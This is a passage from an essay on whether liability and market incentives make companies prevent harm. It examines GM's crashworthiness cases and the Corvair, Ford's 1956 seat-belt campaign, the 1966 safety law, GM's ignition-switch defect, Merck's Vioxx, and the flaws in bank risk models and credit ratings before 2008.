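Two years later another federal appeals court disagreed. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism into his head. GM argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Gibson (1968) replied that collisions were a foreseeable part of driving, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. The court held that a manufacturer had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, though it did not have to build a crash-proof car. Larsen still had to prove that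 GM had failed to take that care.

The decision did not settle the law everywhere. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* reports that courts then had to choose between the two rulings, and that a Maryland court rejected *Larsen*. By 1968 courts had dismissed claims over a Corvair that burst into flames on impact and a Chrysler that broke in two in a high-speed crash.

Before *Larsen*, a victim of the second collision had almost no chance of making a carmaker pay, so GM's wealth made no difference. *Larsen* also came about eighteen months after Congress passed a safety law, so it cannot explain the changes carmakers had already made.

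### Ford's attempt to sell safety

Besides liability, demand from buyers could have given carmakers an incentive to make cars safer. The people hurt in the second collision were mostly buyers and their families, so buyers had good reason to pay for protection if they knew about it.

By the mid-1950s, researchers knew a lot about how people were injured in car crashes. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the Department of Transportation, describes research at Cornell University that began with aircraft crashes and moved on to cars. Police officers and doctors in several states recorded vehicle damage and injuries in detail. The Cornell researchers found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many people believed it would save them. Others estimated that seat belts would cut deaths by 35% to 50%. In 1954 the American Medical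 Association recommended that carmakers consider fitting belts in every car, and by the end of 1955 some doctors wanted the federal government to set standards.

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division of the Ford Motor Company, supported seat belts, as did its chief safety engineer. GM's vice-president for engineering and its safety engineer disputed their value and tried to discourage their adoption, according to Ronan.

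Ford used safety to advertise its 1956 models, under the name Lifeguard Design. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed centre, meant to keep the driver away from the steering column. Seat belts cost an extra $5, and a padded dashboard and sun visors cost $18, according to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, a collectors' site. Ford dropped the campaign within months.

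According to a museum note on The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* agrees that most buyers did not want to spend money on belts and padding. Ronan concludes the opposite. One in seven new-car buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected, even though the belts were uncomfortable and awkward to use. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence that the campaign hurt Ford, which neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet. Curbside Classic lists several explanations for the campaign's end, including an often-told story that GM executives persuaded Ford to stop, but the reason remains unclear.

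One in seven is a good result for a new option, but six in seven buyers would not add $5 to the price of a car that cost around $2,000 for a device that might save their lives. The campaign was too short to show whether more advertising would have changed their minds. Later experience somewhat favours the sceptics, since fewer than one American driver in six wore seat belts in the early 1980s, when every new car had them.

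Frederic Donner, GM's chairman, told the Senate in 1965 that devices such as seat belts had to remain optional until a very high proportion of customers chose them or there was a compelling reason to make them standard (quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *GM president Frederic G. Donner, Testimony*). A company following this policy would wait for its customers to learn about a danger that it was much better placed to study. It also had little reason to teach them, since advertising seat belts reminds people that they may crash. Ronan thinks that Ford's retreat delayed action on safety for almost a decade and may have helped bring about regulation.

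### The Chevrolet Corvair

Unlike poor crash protection, poor handling could cause an accident, and courts already recognised a carmaker's duty to prevent defects of that kind. The Corvair, which GM began selling for the 1960 model year, is therefore a test of how GM behaved when it could be held liable for a defect.

The car had a rear engine and a swing axle. Each rear wheel sat on the end of a half-axle that pivoted near the middle of the car, so the wheel tilted as it moved up and down. In a hard turn, the sideways force on the outer wheel could lift the back of the car, and the bottom of that wheel then swung inwards. This reduced the tyre's grip and raised the car's centre of gravity, so the car might spin or roll over.

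When a driver took a bend too fast, most cars of that period ran wide (understeer), and the driver naturally turned the wheel further. The Corvair also understeered in gentle turns, but in harder ones it began to oversteer, turning more sharply than the driver intended. GM reduced the problem by recommending much lower pressure in the front tyres than in the rear, 15 pounds per square inch against 26. An owner or garage that inflated all four tyres equally removed this protection.

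A stabiliser bar joining the front wheels would have helped, because it made the front tyres more likely to lose grip before the rear ones. GM left it off the standard car until the 1964 models, then redesigned the rear suspension for 1965. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, claimed in *On a Clear Day You Can See General Motors* (1979) that the bar would have cost $15 a car, that senior managers refused it as too expensive, and that they gave way only when the new head of Chevrolet threatened to resign. DeLorean had left GM on bad terms, so his account needs some caution, but the cost is plausible because engineers whom the car's critics consulted later put the price of suitable changes at $11 or $20 a car. GM built more than a million Corvairs with the original suspension, so at $15 each the bar would have cost more than $15m over four years.

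By the autumn of 1964, Corvair owners and victims had brought more than a hundred lawsuits. GM denied negligence, but it settled the first case in June 1964 for $70,000, after three days of trial. It won a major case in California in 1966. The lawsuits may have encouraged GM to change the suspension, but the company could also have been responding to its own engineers or to reviewers.

The lawyer Ralph Nader made GM's Corvair famous with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He charged that the car's design made it prone to spins and rollovers, as Pop History Dig recounts. Corvair sales fell by more than half in 1966, although Ford's new Mustang had also drawn away many likely buyers. GM stopped making the Corvair in 1969.

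Nader later asked the government to investigate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined GM's documents, films and accident records, and in 1971 it tested a 1963 Corvair against five other cars. Engineers braked while cornering, drove over bumps and changed direction suddenly. In the last test, a machine steered sharply and locked the brakes in a sequence chosen to make a car roll over. Supports fixed to the sides, called outriggers, kept the cars from overturning. The Corvair never tipped onto its outriggers, although one of the other cars, a Volkswagen, did in several tests.

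NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the car handled at least as safely as some contemporary models. The Corvair switched from understeer to oversteer when the sideways force reached 40% to 50% of its weight, and it lost control at about 60%, much like other cars. Ordinary drivers rarely went above 30%. Frame-by-frame study of the films suggested that the wheels tucked under only once the car was well into a roll, so NHTSA did not consider the tucking a major cause of rollovers.

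Accident data were mixed on whether the Corvair was more prone to roll over than other light American cars. In a Utah study that adjusted for drivers' ages, a rollover caused the main damage in 9.1% of Corvair accidents, 9.2% of those in other light American cars, and 21.4% of those in Volkswagens and Renaults. In a second study, which counted rollovers without a prior collision, the rate was 14.8% for the Corvair and 10.9% for light American cars.

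This evidence counts heavily against the charge that the Corvair was unusually dangerous, but it leaves some doubt. NHTSA tested only on dry pavement, its procedures had not yet been validated against real driving, and the only early Corvair it drove was a 1963 model. Three independent engineers reviewed the work, but NHTSA refused a request to let outside observers watch the tests. Being no worse than other small cars of 1963 was also a low standard. If NHTSA was right, buyers punished the model that had the worst publicity, even though other small cars were at least as dangerous.

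### The Senate hearings

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened an investigation into traffic safety in March 1965. In July, Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's leaders how much the company had spent on safety research and how much it had earned. They gave figures of about $1.25m and $1.7bn for 1964, so the research cost less than a tenth of 1% of profits. GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, objected that the smaller figure covered only part of GM's safety work. This was fair, because ordinary engineering of brakes, lights and tyres also makes a car safer. The figures therefore don't show GM's total spending on safety, but they do suggest that GM gave very low priority to studying how people were hurt in crashes.

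Doors that burst open were a known cause of death, and Cornell researchers had rated GM's door hinges worse than those of other makers. According to Time, none of the senior GM executives at the hearing had seen the survey. Engineers at GM may well have read it, but it had not reached the people who controlled the budget.

Nader's book attracted little attention until GM's president, James Roche, admitted to the subcommittee in March 1966 that the company had hired detectives to follow him. Roche apologised, the book became a bestseller, and a safety bill passed the Senate by 76 votes to none and the House of Representatives by 365 to none. According to the University of Delaware Library, the carmakers had at first resisted federal action. The Levin Center reports that half a century later Robert Lutz, a former GM executive who disliked Nader and his book, conceded that "there was definitely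 a role for government in auto safety."

Before 1966, GM could afford better crash protection, but it had no legal duty to provide it and faced little pressure from customers. The company knew that its cars injured people in crashes and had access to research on how to prevent many of those injuries. Its engineering managers opposed seat belts, and its top executives left the choice of equipment to customers. Congress imposed a legal duty in 1966. Carmakers had already made front lap belts standard by 1964, after several states required them. Dual brakes and collapsible steering columns became standard on most 1967 models, but only after the hearings, when federal legislation was inevitable.

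The Corvair's case differs because GM could be held liable for the car's handling and was sued over it. GM knew enough from its own tests to offer a stiffer suspension as an option. If DeLorean was right, senior managers refused to make it standard because of the cost. GM corrected the car before Congress acted, so the ordinary incentives seem to have worked after a delay of about four years. The 1972 findings make it hard to say how many people, if any, died because of that delay.

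### What the 1966 law achieved

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of any that did not meet them. It also required makers to tell owners about safety defects. The early standards covered shoulder belts, dashboards, door latches and steering columns designed to collapse in a crash.

The death rate fell a great deal after the law, but it had already been falling for decades. According to federal statistics, there were about 24 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014. The rate fell by a little over 3% a year on average both before and after the law. The earlier decline had stalled, however, and the rate rose slightly between 1961 and 1966. Roads, medical care, drunk driving and the age of drivers also changed over these years, so we cannot tell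 from the overall rate how much the law contributed.

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, tried to isolate the effect of the cars themselves. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), he estimated how well each safety device worked, for instance by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after a manufacturer introduced it. He then calculated how many more people would have died without these devices. He estimated that they saved about 613,500 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaigning group, attributed 3.5 million lives saved from 1966 to 2014 to the law, but its estimate is much less careful. The group seems to have counted the whole fall in the death rate as the law's effect.

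Even Kahane's total does not isolate the effect of regulation. It includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers introduced voluntarily or before a standard required them, and belts saved many more people once state laws made drivers wear them. Some of the improvements would surely have come without the Act, but it is hard to believe that most would have come as quickly, given how carmakers had treated crash protection in the previous decade.

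Peltzman, the economist who had criticised the 1962 drug rules, was also sceptical of car regulation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he used data from before the law to predict how many people would have died without it. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found that the actual death rate was close to his prediction. He argued that buyers would have demanded some of these features anyway, and that people who feel safer drive more dangerously. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did.

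If this were entirely right, the law would have moved the harm from customers to strangers, whom a carmaker has even less reason to protect. Later research has found less offsetting than Peltzman did. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had claimed, and saw no significant sign of extra harm to people outside the car. Using data on individual drivers in Washington State, Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) did find that drivers offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. Drivers probably respond more to some devices than to others, and a collapsible steering column, which few of them notice, seems unlikely to make them reckless.

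### General Motors' ignition switch

Carmakers may have neglected crash protection because they did not have to pay for the consequences, so the early history does not show whether producers' incentives work when they do have to pay. By the 2000s, courts widely recognised a duty to protect people in crashes, federal law required recalls, and studies have found that investors may mark down a carmaker's shares when it announces one. GM still spent about a decade failing to fix a dangerous and very cheap part.

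In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM installed the switch in several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt.

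Customers and GM's own engineers reported stalling in the Cobalt from about 2004. In 2005 GM considered a better switch but did not adopt it. An internal estimate put the added cost at about 90 cents a car and the warranty savings at only 10 to 15 cents. Members of Congress later cited a price of 57 cents for the part. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger version of the switch without giving it a new part number, so investigators who later compared older and newer cars could not see why only the older ones were failing.

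GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. It initially counted 13 deaths, but the administrator of its compensation fund accepted claims for 124. GM paid a $35m fine to NHTSA, $900m to settle a criminal case and almost $600m through the fund. Other lawsuits brought the total above $2bn. Better switches for all 2.6 million cars, at 90 cents each, would have cost about $2.3m, roughly a thousandth as much.

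GM had ample incentive to prevent the defect. Its 2009 bankruptcy left many claims for earlier crashes with the old company, but nobody could have counted on that when GM rejected the better switch in 2005. The failure arose mainly because information did not reach the people who needed it. A 2014 report by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, described years of incompetence and neglect. Engineers treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue because they did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin police officer had made that connection in a 2007 crash report, which GM had but did not act on. Committees discussed the problem repeatedly without anyone taking responsibility for it. Company lawyers handled claims over deaths without alerting the most senior executives, who, the Valukas report found, learned of the defect only shortly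 before the recall.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told employees that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no evidence that anyone had traded safety against cost. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 90-cent estimate unless the engineers believed stalling was harmless. In that case, they compared the price of a better switch with warranty savings because nobody had told them to include deaths, so GM's $2bn liability could not influence their calculation.

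This does not excuse the company. Opening the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Senator Claire McCaskill blamed "tragic management failures" for the deaths. GM had also chosen and paid the investigator who cleared its leaders of a cover-up. When it settled the criminal case in 2015, GM admitted that some employees had known by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. It also admitted that it had failed to tell regulators for about twenty months, so ignorance does not adequately explain its conduct in that period.

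NHTSA had received complaints and twice considered a formal investigation, but did not open one. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in her Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued GM. In 2013 an engineer working for their lawyer took apart old and new switches and discovered the change that DeGiorgio had made seven years earlier. The threat of damages had not made GM investigate properly, but the Meltons' suit gave an outsider the means and the motive to do so.

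## Vioxx and the heart attacks it caused

In May 1999 the drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller. Merck had much more to lose from a dangerous drug than Massengill or Grünenthal did. Investors valued it at about $100bn in 2004, injured American patients could sue it, and Fortune magazine had once named it America's most admired company seven years in a row. The 1962 drug law also required Merck to prove to the FDA that Vioxx was safe and effective. Doctors in the United States had written more than 100 million prescriptions for Vioxx by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

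### Why a painkiller might affect the heart

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 is active all the time and helps protect the stomach lining and make blood clot. COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue and contributes to pain and swelling. Blocking both enzymes relieves pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely leaves COX-1 alone, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain without damaging the stomach.

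The same property raised a worry about the heart. Platelets use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clotting. Blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens the vessels and discourages clotting. Older painkillers reduce both substances, but Vioxx reduces only prostacyclin, so it might make clots more likely. In 1997 a Merck-funded study by Garret FitzGerald, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that Vioxx did interfere with prostacyclin. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, he took the result to Merck before publishing it and had to resist requests to tone down his conclusion. Nobody had yet seen extra heart attacks, so the danger was still only a plausible theory.

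### The VIGOR trial

Stomach and bowel complications from the older painkillers killed an estimated 16,500 Americans a year, so a gentler drug could do a great deal of good. Merck tested whether Vioxx was gentler in a trial called VIGOR. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, in 22 countries, to Vioxx or naproxen. The half on Vioxx took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug a patient was taking. After a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had suffered ulcers, bleeding and similar problems about half as often as those on naproxen.

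In the trial, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The researchers described this as a reduction in heart attacks among patients on naproxen, and Merck interpreted it the same way. This was possible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, and the trial had no placebo group to show how many heart attacks the patients would have had on neither drug. But if Vioxx caused none of the heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented about four in five. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents roughly a quarter to a third. Researchers at the University of Berne later combined eleven observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of only 14%. *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk* reports that five of six later reviews found that naproxen made no difference to the risk.

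The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, cited an internal memo showing that at least two of the authors knew about them more than four months before publication. Including them raises the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen, and raises the relative risk (the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) from 4.25 to 5. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the paper was first submitted. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The editors stood by their concern because the cut-off date for stomach problems was a month later.

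The missing cases made the danger look smaller, but any doctor who read the paper could still see a fourfold difference in heart attacks. That doctor could reasonably have prescribed Vioxx to some patients anyway. The Vioxx group had 21 fewer cases of serious bleeding, perforation or obstruction than the naproxen group, and 16 more heart attacks. That might have been a worthwhile trade-off for someone with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers, but the patient's doctor needed to know about both effects.

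### What Merck told doctors

Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives promoting Vioxx to doctors. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, reviewed over 20,000 pages of company documents to see what Merck had told them to say. His memo to Democrats on a House committee, *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), describes a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card, which Merck gave its representatives after the VIGOR trial. The pamphlet left out VIGOR and used older data, which the FDA considered unsuitable for judging safety, to suggest that patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times more likely to die of heart disease than patients on Vioxx.

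In February 2001 advisers to the FDA voted that doctors should hear about the heart attacks in VIGOR. Merck then told its representatives not to raise the trial with doctors, and to answer questions about it with "I cannot discuss the study with you." The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a new label, which mentioned the heart attacks but described their significance as unknown. The FDA had to negotiate because it could not order a company to change a label until Congress gave it that power in 2007. Sales of Vioxx were still $2.5bn in 2003.

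Waxman was a critic of the drug industry and was writing for political allies. He had no documents from Merck's competitors, so he could not say whether Merck's methods were unusual. But the instructions he quotes are Merck's own, and they are hard to defend even if everyone at the company believed the naproxen explanation, because a doctor who had seen the evidence might have disagreed.

### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

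The evidence that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from a trial of a different use for the drug: stopping polyps, small growths that can become cancerous, from returning in the large bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on this trial, called APPROVe. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed to take either 25 mg of Vioxx, the normal maximum dose for long-term use, or a placebo for three years. An outside committee reviewed every suspected clot, heart attack and stroke without knowing which treatment the person had taken.

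Forty-six patients on Vioxx had one of these events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Adjusted for the time each group spent in treatment, the relative risk was 1.92, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.11. Naproxen could not explain this result because nobody in the trial had been assigned to take it. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

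Merck stressed that the two groups had looked alike for the first 18 months, which implied that short-term users were safe, but there were too few events in that period to show this. The researchers in Berne, who pooled Merck's other trials, found a similar increase in trials shorter than six months, though that estimate was also uncertain. MDedge's *Merck trial confirms Vioxx's CV toxicity* reports that when researchers followed the APPROVe patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment, the totals came to 76 events on Vioxx and 46 on placebo.

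### How many people Vioxx harmed

The best-known estimate is that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An FDA drug-safety scientist and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer, published it in 2005. They started from 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. They assumed that a high dose multiplied the risk of a heart attack by five, as in VIGOR, and a standard dose by two, as in APPROVe. For the risk without Vioxx, they used rates from two earlier studies, 7.9 and 12.4 cases per 1,000 people a year, which gave the low and high ends of the range. They also noted that 44% of such cases in the country were fatal.

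These assumptions are probably on the high side. The same researchers had examined the records of 1.4 million Californians taking anti-inflammatory drugs. Compared with people who had stopped taking such drugs, those on high doses of Vioxx had about three times the risk, and those on standard doses had 1.23 times the risk, an increase that could be due to chance. With these figures, the same calculation gives about 31,000 to 50,000 extra cases. Serious heart disease was also less common in the Californian records, at about 3.5 cases per 1,000 people a year. Using that rate as well lowers the estimate to about 14,000, which is probably too low because the patients on Vioxx were older than the others. The true number could be anywhere in this range, but even the lowest estimate is more than a hundred times the death toll from Elixir Sulfanilamide.

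### Harm hidden in a common disease

Thalidomide caused injuries so unusual that individual doctors could notice a pattern. But heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, and one caused by Vioxx looked like any other. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug doubles this to 1%. A doctor with 100 patients taking it would see, on average, one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and would have no reason to suspect the drug.

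Only a comparison between large groups can reveal this kind of harm. Let *p₁* be the yearly risk without the drug and *p₂* the risk with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of patients they then need in each of two groups, followed for a year, is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

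For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, this gives about 4,700 patients in each group, or 9,300 in all. On average, about 23 patients would have heart attacks in the group without the drug and 47 in the group with it. VIGOR was slightly smaller, and most of its patients took part for less than a year. It was large enough to reveal a fivefold difference, but it would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of revealing a doubling from 0.5%.

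The number needed depends heavily on how common the injury is without the drug. In each row of this table, the drug injures five extra patients per 1,000 each year.

| Yearly risk without the drug | Yearly risk with it | Patients needed for a one-year trial | Share of injuries among users that the drug caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 3,200 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 9,300 | 50% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 62,000 | 9% |

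The drug does the same amount of harm in all three cases, but its maker is much less likely to find the harm, or to pay for it, when the disease is common. A patient who sues usually has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. If the relative risk is *R*, the drug caused *(R − 1)/R* of the injuries among its users. For all the events in APPROVe, this is 48%, just short of the more than 50% a patient would need on statistics alone. For heart problems alone, where the relative risk was 2.8, it is 64%. A company whose drug almost doubles a risk could therefore injure thousands of people without owing any of them compensation.

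Courts also consider each patient's age, habits and medical history, and juries do not follow a formula. In the first Vioxx trial, in 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253m to the widow of Robert Ernst, who had died of an irregular heartbeat. A state cap on damages cut this to about $26m, and in 2008 an appeals court overturned the award because she had not proved that a clot caused by Vioxx had killed him. Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) reports that by September 2006 Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits and had won four trials and lost four.

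### What Merck earned and what it paid

Vioxx brought in roughly $11bn over its life. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85bn, without admitting fault, to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, or about $180,000 each before lawyers' fees. In 2011 it paid the federal government and the states another $950m, made up of $321.6m in criminal fines and a $628.4m civil settlement (AP, *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*, 2011). In 2016 it agreed to pay shareholders $830m. Including well over $1bn in legal costs, the total was more than $7.5bn.

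Merck pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved it for that disease, while the civil settlement covered its statements about heart safety, according to NEJM's *Merck Pleads Guilty and Pays $950 Million for Illegal Promotion of Vioxx* (2011). The criminal charge was misbranding, as with Massengill in 1937.

If half of Merck's Vioxx sales were profit after manufacturing, research and marketing costs, the company lost money on the drug. But it paid for only part of the harm. If 27% of the 14,000 extra cases in the lowest estimate above were fatal, as in the Californian records, about 3,800 people died. In 2008 the Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $5.8m, which puts the deaths alone at $22bn, nearly four times what Merck paid patients and governments together. Accounting for the old age of many victims and the serious bleeding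 that Vioxx spared other patients would lower this figure somewhat, but using a higher estimate of the number of victims would raise it many times over.

Merck's shareholders lost far more when the company withdrew Vioxx. The shares fell by 27% that day, which took about $27bn off the company's value, as investors allowed for lost sales as well as lawsuits. The prospect of such a loss gives a company a strong reason to develop safe drugs. But once a drug is on the market, the loss comes when the company confirms the danger, so its managers have a reason to put off looking for it.

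### What Merck knew

Merck has a serious defence. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Bresalier and colleagues note that, before APPROVe, pooled trials had shown no significant difference between Vioxx and a placebo, and observational studies had given conflicting results. From 1998, Merck had outside committees review heart problems in its Vioxx trials. It paid for APPROVe and withdrew the drug within days of the result, although the FDA had not asked it to. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, told the Senate that his own wife had taken it until the day of the withdrawal.

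The researchers in Berne thought the evidence had been good enough much earlier. They calculated that by the end of 2000 the combined trials showed that Vioxx more than doubled the risk of a heart attack, and that chance was an unlikely explanation. But the trials against a placebo showed almost no increase, and VIGOR supplied much of the combined evidence, which weakens their case. Those placebo trials, however, included too few heart attacks to be reassuring.

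Merck's leaders knew about the warning, unlike GM's executives during the ignition switch failure. In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, wrote in an email that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked, as he had feared. He later accepted the naproxen explanation. Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate, and his firm's 1,700-page report cost $21m. He found that senior managers had acted with integrity, but *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* (FDAnews) says he also criticised public statements that played down the danger. A lawyer not involved in the litigation told the Los Angeles Times that the conclusion of Merck's own counsel "cannot possibly be surprising" (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*).

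Martin may well have been right that nobody at Merck sold a drug they believed was killing people. The company had two explanations for VIGOR's results. Accepting one would have cost it $2.5bn a year in sales, and its senior scientists and managers settled on the other without running a trial designed to decide between them. Such a trial would have been difficult, because people with painful arthritis cannot easily take a placebo for a year. But Merck could have run one, since it would have needed 9,300 patients, only slightly more than the company had recruited for VIGOR. Merck's own research did end the harm, but four and a half years after the first clear warning, and most of the patients who took Vioxx started it during that time.

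## Banks' and rating agencies' risk models before 2008

Merck's customers bore most of the harm from Vioxx, and the company took years to compensate any of them. But the banks that misjudged American mortgages before 2008 kept many of the faulty products themselves, so they lost money within months of the products failing, without any victim having to find or sue them. If making a firm pay for its mistakes were enough to prevent them, these banks should have avoided large losses. Yet UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8bn in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). Much of the explanation is how banks and rating agencies measured risk.

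### What Value at Risk leaves out

A large bank has thousands of investments, and its managers want to know how much they could lose on all of them together. From the 1990s many banks relied on Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is estimated not to exceed on a stated share of days. If a portfolio's one-day 99% VaR is $10m, the bank expects to lose no more than $10m on 99 days out of 100. It expects a bigger loss on the remaining day, but VaR gives no indication of how much bigger. These two invented portfolios have the same VaR:

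| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 99% of days | $10m or less | $10m or less |
| Loss on almost all other days | $11m | $11m |
| Loss on one day in 10,000 | $11m | $2bn |
| 99% VaR | $10m | $10m |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | $11m | About $31m |

Markets are open about 250 days a year, so Portfolio B's $2bn loss happens on average once in 40 years. A bank that checked five years of daily results would have an 88% chance of finding no such loss.

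VaR can also make a losing trade look profitable. Portfolio B's rare loss costs an average of $50m a year. If a trader takes on that risk in return for $30m a year, the bank loses $20m a year on average. But in most years the trade appears to earn $30m without adding risk, because VaR stays the same. A trader who has to keep VaR below a limit therefore has a reason to choose trades whose losses are very rare and very large, and may do so without realising it.

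### How risky loans became top-rated securities

Banks bought thousands of mortgages, many of them "subprime" loans to people with poor credit records, and sold securities that paid out what the borrowers repaid. They divided each pool of loans into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbed the first losses and paid the most interest. The top tranche lost nothing until losses had wiped out every tranche below it. Rating agencies, which grade the safety of debt, could therefore give the top tranche their highest grade, AAA, even when the underlying loans were risky.

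Whether the top tranche deserved that grade depended on how likely the borrowers were to default together. In a simple example, a pool holds five loans, each with a 5% chance of default. The bottom tranche loses money if any loan defaults, and the top tranche only if all five do.

| How the defaults are related | Chance that at least one loan defaults | Chance that all five default |
|---|---|---|
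| Independent | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| A housing crash, with a 10% chance, raises each loan's risk from 2% to 32% | 17% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The average number of defaults is the same in all three cases. An analyst could estimate the risk of each loan exactly and still underestimate the risk to the top tranche by a factor of 160,000, by treating loans that always default together as independent. Even a one-in-ten chance of a housing crash makes the top tranche about a thousand times riskier than if defaults were independent. House prices had not fallen heavily across the whole United States since the 1930s, so recent records provided little evidence of how many borrowers would default together if prices did fall that way.

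Banks then repeated the process by combining middle-ranking tranches from many mortgage pools into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and dividing it into new tranches. Each middle-ranking tranche had only a thin layer of protection beneath it, and a nationwide housing crash could wipe out most of these tranches at once. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that losses can suddenly exhaust a CDO's lower tranches, so its AAA tranche is less safe than an AAA government bond. The rating agencies had not allowed for such sudden losses.

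The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO failing within five years at 0.12%. About 28% failed, more than 200 times the predicted share. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. A downgrade doesn't necessarily mean a loss, however, and the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA securities backed directly by home loans had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. The ratings were much less accurate for CDOs, whose safety depended most heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults.

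The agencies had weak incentives to rate securities accurately. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. An agency lost nothing directly when a security failed, and American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375bn to settle government claims in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864m in 2017. But the agencies' weak incentives do not explain why banks trusted the ratings when investing their own money.

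### The securities UBS kept

UBS assembled CDOs and sold most of the tranches. The safest tranches, called "super senior", ranked above the other AAA tranches and paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. UBS kept these and held about $50bn of them just before the crisis. It lost $21.7bn on them, about half of its write-downs.

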